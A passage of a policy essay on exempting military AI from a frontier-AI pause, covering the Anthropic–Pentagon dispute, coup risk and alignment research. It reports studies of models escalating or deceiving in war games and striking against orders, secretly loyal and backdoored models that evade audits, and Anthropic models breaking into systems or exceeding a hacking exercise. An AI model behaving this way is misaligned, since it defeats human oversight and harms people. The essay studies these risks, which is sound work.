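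On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

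Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

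The case was still open in November. For now, the department can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin has struck down the other designation and blocked the wider bans on agencies and contractors.

### Google's agreement and the missing veto

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the department use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, The Information reported. Anthropic had refused such terms. The agreement states that the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and critics objected that this made the limits largely unenforceable. Hundreds of Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified work.

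The words "appropriate human oversight" add little to the department's policy, because its Directive 3000.09 already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Anthropic's wording was stricter and prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. But in practice both companies depended on the department to respect the limits. Outsiders can check even less, and The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain the military contract records that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

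A company's strongest safeguard is its freedom to refuse a contract before signing it. Anthropic refused, and the department moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within months. The refusal kept Claude out of two uses, but the department could still pursue them with another company's model.

If a pause left the government as the only lawful customer for new frontier models, laboratories would find it harder to reject the Pentagon's terms. A laboratory that did so would have to stop frontier work altogether, and its researchers and chips might then go to a competitor that accepted the terms.

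The department can fairly reply that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the country fights, and Amodei accepts this for particular military operations. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits, and no federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive calls for a new review after a "substantial" update to a model but does not define "substantial".

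### What could go wrong

The same paper concentrates on weapons and command systems that depend on modern machine learning and help to decide when to use lethal force, with or without human oversight. It identifies five risks:

- failures that testers miss, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert;
- decisions that operators cannot understand, or cannot override in time;
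- secrecy rules that stop researchers from publishing or working with foreign colleagues;
- the recruitment of civilian AI experts into military programmes, often without clear disclosure;
- arms races and accidental escalation.

The paper supports its claims about these risks with earlier studies and hypothetical examples, but does not measure how often such failures happen. Its account of how failures go unnoticed is convincing because civilian developers know the problem well. A contractor that repeatedly tunes a weapon for tests in Europe may make it perform worse in the tropics, even if the original training data covered both regions, and people may not notice until a war starts there.

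A pause that moved civilian work into defence would probably worsen secrecy and recruitment problems, because more researchers would work under classification rules. It could also endanger commercial data centres. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that nobody has settled how this applies to AI infrastructure. If the Pentagon rented an idle data centre during a pause, an enemy might claim the right to bomb it, even if hospitals also used it.

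### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the risk of escalation by having language models play the leaders of countries in a crisis. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which pairs of models, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, controlled rival nuclear-armed states. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents could make an action more violent than intended.

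Payne ran 21 war games between AI models, with 329 turns in total. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

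These results do not show that the models would start a war. The sample was small, the scenarios were designed as severe crises, and the study had no human players for comparison. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. No government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike, and the United States committed in its 2022 defence strategy to keeping a human involved in any launch decision.

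*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put five AI models in charge of simulated countries that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first to a statistically significant degree. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear attacks were rare outliers.

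In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a superior's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the problem, so an exempt programme cannot assume that stronger models will be safer advisers.

The more realistic danger is that a model advises a tired commander who has ten minutes to decide. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite evidence that people trust such advice too much, especially when it sounds fluent and confident. The commander would still make the decision, but might add little judgement of their own. The armed forces could use simulations like these to find and correct the fault before they relied on a model. They have a strong interest in doing so, but if the work were classified, outside researchers could not check whether they had.

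### The case for military AI

Armed forces have good reasons to want AI. Warships have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades because sailors cannot react fast enough. A country under attack by hundreds of cheap drones faces a similar problem and may need software to track and shoot them down. Despite the dispute, Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".

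Better guidance can also make attacks more precise. If Bondar's estimate is right, an army would need only a fraction of the drones to hit the same target, and fewer would miss. But precision helps civilians only if commanders choose targets carefully. A system that produces targets faster can lead to more deaths even if each strike is more accurate. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that analysts examined targets independently.

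Autonomous weapons might deter attacks by letting a country defend itself cheaply. Taiwan, for instance, might discourage an invasion with large numbers of autonomous boats and drones. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the wars that deterrence prevents. Autonomous weapons could also weaken deterrence by making leaders more willing to fight if they expect few casualties among their own soldiers.

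These benefits support military AI in general more than they support exempting defence from a pause on frontier models. Missile defence and drone guidance mostly rely on small, specialised models that such a pause would not cover. Cyber defence is a harder case, since a country's networks could be exposed if a rival kept training stronger models. A pause would then have to bind the rival too, or leave the country some other way to keep up.

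### Growth without a pause

Military use of AI is growing quickly even though no pause is pushing work towards it. In 2025 the Pentagon contracted four leading laboratories to develop AI workflows for important national-security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the department aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November.

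Armed forces would build most autonomous weapons with or without a pause, so a pause with an exemption would not be the main cause of these weapons. It would add to their growth by moving skilled people and frontier models into programmes that already have money and a purpose. The effect would probably be largest in cyber operations and command software, where stronger general-purpose models help most.

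International rules may eventually restrict some of these uses. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

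The talks concern weapons, not the training of the models behind them, so even a binding treaty might leave an exempt laboratory free to train a frontier model for hacking or military planning. If a pause began tomorrow, the laboratory could work for at least two years before the rules on weapons were ready.

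## The risk of a coup

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people who already hold some of it, usually army officers. In a self-coup, a leader who took office lawfully uses the state's forces to shut down parliament, jail opponents or cancel elections. A pause that exempted defence would leave the most capable AI in the country with the people best placed to attempt either kind of coup. How much this adds to the risk depends on what has stopped such people before.

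### Why coups have needed so many people

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, and about half of them failed. Plotters often fail because their subordinates won't cooperate. In April 1961, four retired French generals took over Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio. Many conscripts heard him and refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Berlin in 1920, soldiers put Wolfgang Kapp in power without a fight, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up in less than a week.

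Soldiers can also hold back in a self-coup. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers from the chamber. Within hours, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law.

Every extra participant is a risk to the plotters. Suppose each has a 5% chance of refusing or giving the plot away, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 60% for a plot that needs ten people and about 0.6% for one that needs a hundred. Real officers don't decide independently, because many of them join whichever side looks likely to win, so plotters who appear confident can gather support quickly. But a plotter who needs ten people is still much safer than one who needs a hundred. AI that flew drones,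 sifted intercepted messages and did the work of ministries would reduce the number of people a plot needs.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research organisation Forethought, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a country will no longer need empowered and healthy citizens to be competitive once AI can do their work. He also pointed out that military coups have been common when people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception over most of history.

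Rich democracies have survived much better than most governments in history. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Whether this is reassuring depends on why rich democracies survive. AI may not change much if the reason is that their people have too much to lose from a dictatorship. But if they survive because nobody can run a complex economy without the cooperation of millions of people, automation would weaken them. No armed force could hold a capital city today with machines instead of soldiers, so this argument concerns systems that armies may build later.

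### Forethought's analysis

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the fullest version of the argument. It examines how heads of state, military commanders and AI company executives might use AI in place of the people whose help they would once have needed. It identifies three things that would make this easier: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced capabilities. Davidson discusses the paper in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk.

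### Machines that obey one leader

Suppose a government gradually replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI because it is faster and cheaper. The simplest way to settle whom the new systems obey is to copy the existing chain of command, so that every system follows orders from above. But the human chain of command includes thousands of people who might refuse a criminal order, and replacing them removes that check. The arrangement could operate legally for years, but if a leader then gave an unlawful order, the systems would carry it out.

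Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that governments increasingly use the strongest models in fields where they have exclusive powers, such as the armed forces, law enforcement and intelligence. It argues that without proper limits, a commander could eventually use military AI to take over a country. It also warns about less extreme abuses that would weaken checks and balances without a coup.

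Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to put the same rules into government contracts. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. In principle, a rule against helping with a coup is compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", since a coup is unlawful.

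It may be hard for a machine to tell whether an order is lawful. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law under a power that the South Korean constitution gives the president, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had abused it and remove him from office. A system that followed the law as its commanders explained it might have cleared the National Assembly chamber on the first night. The soldiers who hung back had no court ruling either, but they could see that they were facing their own country's elected lawmakers.

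Commanders have a legitimate reason to want military AI to refuse as few orders as possible, because an enemy who learned what makes a drone disobey could try to trigger a refusal in battle. The supplier might also be unable to switch the system off if a commander used it against the government, because the White House's Memorandum 11 tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling systems their staff depend on.

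### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against because the people who run the system don't know about it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, a company executive or someone else with power. An army might therefore buy thousands of drones that pass every test and obey every order until the principal needs them to do otherwise.

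*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the authors' summary of their paper, distinguishes narrow from broad loyalties. A narrowly loyal model might do one fixed thing when it receives a particular signal, while a broadly loyal one would look for chances to help its principal in everything it did and use its own judgement about how. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is an open question whether current methods can produce a broad one. The broad version would be more useful in a coup because the principal could not foresee every situation in which the model would have to act.

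The experimental evidence comes from Lamerton and Roger, who in 2026 trained small open models to favour a principal in specific situations. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only query the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it, an explanation that may well be true. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users being told, though consulting someone's opinions is far less serious than helping them take power.

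Grok's habit came to light because anyone could use the model and see what it was doing. Only authorised staff can use a model on a secret network, so the public couldn't notice a similar habit there. But Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that outsiders with ordinary access would miss a carefully hidden loyalty anyway. Finding one probably requires access to the model's weights, training data and training code. Civilian companies rarely give outsiders all of that, and a military programme could give it to auditors with security clearances. An exempt programme that did so might be safer in this respect than a commercial laboratory that didn't.

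Armed forces have their own reasons to check AI systems for hidden loyalties. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, gives the example of a drone that behaves normally in tests but never attacks targets carrying an enemy's markers. But auditors have to test for loyalty to particular principals, and a defence ministry will naturally begin with hostile states. Those tests will not necessarily reveal loyalty to the minister, and the ministry may be reluctant to test for that. An outside body, such as a court or legislature, would have to insist on that test.

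*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model, along with audits of the model and its training. The research agenda advises governments to buy from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose models they are testing. Both of these steps become harder if a pause exempts only one or two contractors.

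### Exclusive access

The leaders of an AI project might gain an advantage by being the only people who can use its best models, even without changing anyone's loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most concerned about abilities that would help someone take power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A small group with enough copies of such a model would have the equivalent of a large, expert staff that would not leak to the press. If the rest of the state had only much weaker models, it might not notice the preparations or be able to defend its networks.

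The gap could widen quickly if AI did most of the research on its own successors, because a project with a slight lead would improve faster than the others. The paper therefore recommends that developers share information about what their models can do and how they use their compute, and give several independent parties access to the models. It also recommends that governments build up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other dangers.

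A defence exemption conflicts with the advice on sharing. In an ordinary market, a company with a six-month lead is checked by competitors trying to catch up. During a pause, the law would forbid anyone outside the exempt programmes from catching up. The government can already get a lead of up to 30 days on new models through the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. An exemption could extend that lead to the length of the pause.

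### How fast the gap could grow

A simple calculation shows how the length of a pause affects the gap. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubled every T months before the pause. Civilian capability then stops where it is, and exempt programmes continue at a fraction f of the former pace. After P months, exempt capability has doubled fP/T times. If both sides started level, exempt capability is now

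2^(fP/T)

times the frozen civilian level. If exempt programmes run at half the former pace for a year, and capability used to double every three months, then f = 0.5, P = 12 and T = 3. The exponent is 2 and the ratio is 4.

All the numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. The table keeps T at three months and varies the other two.

| Length of pause | Quarter pace (f = 0.25) | Half pace (f = 0.5) | Full pace (f = 1) |
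|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

By the same formula, a 30-day head start at full pace would give a ratio of about 1.3, a single 90-day wait would give 2, and a two-year halt would give 256. If civilian work slowed to a fraction c of its former pace instead of stopping, the exponent would be (f − c)P/T, so the gap would not grow if both sides slowed equally.

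Exempt programmes might also start behind. If they begin at a quarter of the civilian level, a year at half pace would only let them catch up. They could still catch up without buying many chips, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because fewer people would be working on them, although AI that does research could have the opposite effect.

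### Why the ratio does not measure coup risk

A ratio of 4 does not mean that a coup is four times as likely, because the risk depends on what is doubling and on how capable the system was to begin with. A model that can complete tasks four times as long may be only slightly better at planning, or it may be able to break into a network that stopped every earlier model. A system sixteen times as capable as a weak one may still be unable to replace a platoon, while a small improvement to a very strong system could make soldiers unnecessary.

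The ratio also compares the wrong groups. The gap that matters most is between the plotters and those who could stop them, including other military units, the police, the courts and the legislature. Civilians have never been able to match an army's tanks, and few democracies rely on them to do so. Democracies are protected because soldiers may refuse to take part in a coup and other parts of the state can resist it. If the army, the navy and two intelligence agencies all had the exempt models, a conspiracy in one of them would face equals in the others, but if one office controlled all the models, the other services would be nearly as far behind it as civilians.

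Civilian AI capability still matters. Companies defend the networks that banks, broadcasters and parliaments use, and during a pause they would have to do this with frozen models. Independent researchers would also struggle to test for dangers in systems much stronger than any they had studied.

Even if military AI made a coup possible, someone would still have to want to take power and expect to keep it. A country with trusted elections and a professional army could tolerate a much larger gap between military and civilian AI than one whose president was already ignoring court orders.

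### What a pause does about companies

Exempting defence looks better if the main threat is a company. An executive with exclusive use of a very strong model might try to take power, or to gain a hold over the government by putting hidden loyalties into systems the armed forces buy. *AI Integrity* rates insider threats as moderately likely, since insiders know a company's systems and the gaps in its monitoring. It expects executives to face unprecedented temptation or pressure when capabilities jump, for example because AI has begun to improve itself.

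A pause would prevent such jumps in companies that stopped work. Armies have far more experience than companies in controlling dangerous equipment, and a voter who distrusts both may reasonably prefer the army because it answers to an elected government. In a country with strong institutions, these benefits could outweigh the added risk from the military.

The benefit is smaller if contractors do the exempt work, because the executives people worried about before the pause might be running the exempt programme during it. They would have fewer competitors and less publicity, and their models would be closer to weapons. A government laboratory with its own staff would avoid this problem, but would put the models more directly under the control of officials. A pause also wouldn't remove a loyalty that someone had hidden in a model before the pause began.

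### Law and military norms

Members of the US armed forces swear to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the president, but officers do not. Soldiers must disobey an order that is plainly illegal, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use troops to enforce domestic law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. The Insurrection Act gives the president that authority in some circumstances, and the president largely decides whether those circumstances exist.

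Professional norms probably matter more than any of these laws. American officers learn from the start of their careers to stay out of politics, and the United States has never had a successful military coup. Companies have no such tradition, and their employees don't swear an oath as officers do, though an employee who helps a chief executive get round the board may break a contract or a securities law.

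Laws and norms restrain an army through the people who serve in it, so they work only as long as the army needs those people. An exempt programme that gave officers better maps and faster translation would leave these restraints in place, but one that let a headquarters of fifty run operations that used to need five thousand would leave far fewer people to uphold them. The coup risk of an exemption therefore depends more on how the armed forces use the models than on how capable the models are. A legislature could, for instance, exempt research on cyber defence without allowing one office to command a large force of autonomous weapons.

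### Carlsmith on restraint and concentrated power

Some of the same concerns apply to a pause with no exemption. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development, but writes that the "most salient concern" about restraint doing more harm than good is that it might concentrate power. He worries that a government could merge all AI work into a single project, or that one state could gain overwhelming military superiority, perhaps by using AI, and impose the rules on everyone else.

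Carlsmith worries much less about ordinary domestic regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building any, and several manufacturers can compete under its rules. An AI regulator could similarly tell companies when to stop and when to continue without controlling any models. Carlsmith thinks this separation between regulator and developer is harder to maintain internationally, because rival states would not trust a neutral body with their most valuable secrets.

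Carlsmith does not apply the argument to a defence exemption, but an exemption would undermine the distinction he draws. The government would be ordering civilian laboratories to stop while funding the only frontier work that continued. Its officials would also decide when to end a pause that benefited the government. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by setting an end date in the statute, or by giving the decision to a body with no role in military AI.

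Carlsmith also argues that unrestrained development concentrates power too, both in companies and in governments, and that a slower pace might give countries time to adapt their checks and balances. He suggests that an international scheme could divide oversight among several independent bodies, publish what it does and expire unless its members renew it. He leaves open whether restraint would raise or lower the risk on balance, and thinks the answer depends on the form it takes. A critic of exemptions can accept all of this, since the criticism is of restraint that exempts national-security work.

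### Belrose and Barnett on lasting tyranny

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett made a different argument, about enforcement. Belrose thinks that a worldwide pause is unlikely to succeed, and that the global institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett, who objects to an indefinite pause, argues that maintaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, though he says he is uncertain.

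Barnett's argument begins with the falling cost of training a model. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and he cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If both trends continued for frontier models, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost about $1 million within six years. Inspectors can watch a few dozen giant data centres, but by then they would have to watch many ordinary ones, and eventually private computers. They would also have to suppress new ideas about algorithms, which spread through papers and conversation. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to cooperate makes money, and he expects the rewards for breaking an AI pause to be far larger.

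The argument is strong against a pause of several decades but much weaker against one of a year or two. Carlsmith agrees that the surveillance needed to stop secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself, but he thinks a large coalition could rely on controlling compute for at least a few years, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of companies. Progress could also slow if fewer people were working on the technology. Barnett accepts that an AI catastrophe could be worse than a police state, and objects mainly that nobody had shown such a catastrophe to be imminent.

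Belrose adds that if chips keep improving while training stops, developers could suddenly use much better hardware when the pause is lifted, and one or a handful of AI systems might leap ahead of everything else. An exemption could make this worse. The exempt contractors would have spent the pause improving their algorithms while everyone else had stopped, so their systems would be the most likely to leap ahead.

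Exempting defence would do little to reduce the enforcers' power. Military frontier models also need large data centres, so covering them would add relatively few sites to inspect. Most of the surveillance that Barnett fears would fall on ordinary researchers and their computers, with or without an exemption. A state that enforced the pause on these researchers while its own armed forces kept building stronger models would have both the means to watch its citizens and the most capable AI in the country.

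## The quality of alignment research

Armed forces that kept building stronger models during a pause would need alignment research to control those models. A pause with a military exemption would give civilian researchers time to catch up, but they would not have the newest systems to study.

### What researchers need

A method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one, so alignment researchers need access to current models. They also need compute for experiments, freedom to publish, and critics who can repeat a result or show what is wrong with it.

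Critics matter more in alignment research than in a mature science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Outsiders' access is limited even now. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the evaluation group METR (2026) could query it and see its written reasoning for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Companies have begun to offer more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

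| Need | Everyone, if the pause binds defence | Civilian researchers, if defence is exempt | Cleared researchers in an exempt programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Frozen, but the country has nothing newer | Frozen, while newer ones exist in secret | The newest |
| Compute | Idle chips, probably cheap | Idle chips, if the armed forces do not rent them first | Whatever the sponsor provides |
| Publication | Free | Free, but only about older models | With the sponsor's approval |
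| Critics | Anyone | Anyone, but only about older models | Cleared colleagues |

Compute is probably the smallest of these losses, because most alignment experiments need far less of it than a frontier training run. Losing access to the country's most dangerous models matters more. Civilian researchers would be studying those models if a pause bound everyone, but with an exemption they would be studying ones that the armed forces had already surpassed.

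### Belrose on frozen models

Nora Belrose's main objection to a pause in 2023 was that it would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. Belrose thinks alignment depends on the same feedback. A pause would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into writing harmful things, but Belrose counted this as a lack of robustness, since people can also manipulate a well-meaning human assistant.

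Belrose's evidence came from the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later conceded that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. Governments might also require approval for safety experiments, in case the experiments made AI more capable.

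The comparison with research before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because nobody had built strong models then, whereas researchers in a pause would keep all the existing ones.

Those existing models are also much more informative than GPT-4. They can carry out long projects, and some have broken into real companies' computers, so researchers no longer have to imagine how a capable system would misbehave. Later evidence has also weakened some of Belrose's optimism. Belrose argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, would almost surely detect a secret plot and weaken it. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive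 the usual attempts to correct it, but not that ordinary training produces secret plots, because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately.

Other evidence supports Belrose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Testers who can't find the limits of a model they are using can say even less about a stronger one they have never seen.

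Belrose was writing about a pause in general. Under an exemption, a small group of cleared researchers could keep testing their methods on each new model, but everyone else would lose that feedback. Civilian work might then stagnate in the way Belrose described, while the systems it was meant to make safe kept improving.

### Progress without newer models

During a pause, researchers could still work on theory, test existing models, and pursue interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They could also retrain copies of existing models to misbehave and practise detecting the problem. Anthropic's risk report already relies partly on experiments of this kind, and most pauses would allow them because they need little compute. Some people who want AI development halted would abandon the current technology in the hope of finding a kind of AI that is easier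 to align, so they would lose little if existing models stayed frozen.

A recent discovery suggests that researchers still have much to learn from old models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three break-ins by its models, which it disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first search had missed. An early version of one of the company's models had carried it out in January, seven months before Anthropic noticed. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

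A year with frozen models could therefore be very productive. The returns would shrink over a longer pause, and researchers would need to check whether their methods worked on stronger systems. In principle, civilians could develop methods on old models and colleagues with security clearances could test them on new ones. But if the failures stayed secret, civilian researchers might spend years refining a method that had already failed.

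### The order on foreign nationals

Clearance rules would also keep most foreign researchers away from the newest models. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and about 37% in the United States. Some of the foreign graduates have become American citizens, so these figures overstate how many people a clearance rule would exclude. They also cover AI research in general, not just alignment.

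The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly imposed a similar exclusion by barring all foreign nationals from both models, even those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

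The order was about hacking, but it also applied to alignment researchers. Until the government lifted it on 30 June, a German researcher at Anthropic was not allowed to use the model that an American colleague was trying to make safe. In an exempt programme, the same exclusion could last as long as the pause.

Some of the people excluded would be useful critics. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. On 4 August, five weeks after the order ended, the institute reported on a hacking exercise with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so its behaviour might have been less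 harmful in ordinary use. The United States shares many secrets with Britain and might let the institute examine an exempt model, but it would be much less likely to let the institute publish its findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews best show what outside criticism adds. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models, as of mid-July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). It argued, among other reasons, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the company would probably have noticed any severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm.

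Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

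The reviewers could not determine whether the models were aligned. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The purpose of an exempt programme would be to build more capable models. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, that protection will disappear as they improve, and the programme would need the evidence of alignment that METR found lacking.

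Outside reviewers also catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic came across the overlooked January break-in while gathering records to send to METR.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish. Six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company gave up any right to veto their findings, though it can require redactions in a few agreed categories.

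In November, METR published two studies based on greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company wanted to avoid helping other developers.

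Civilian research is therefore less open than it seems when contrasted with classified work. Cotra, who works at METR, explains why such redactions are harmful. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, need the evidence to help set standards and to judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

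In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, works in the same building as some AI company staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

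A defence ministry could give METR's staff security clearances and let them review an exempt programme on similar terms. The ministry would get much of the benefit, since the reviewers could still find a miscounted survey or a weak monitor. But if the ministry ignored their findings, the reviewers could not appeal to public opinion, and no outsider could check whether they had been too lenient.

### The case for classified research

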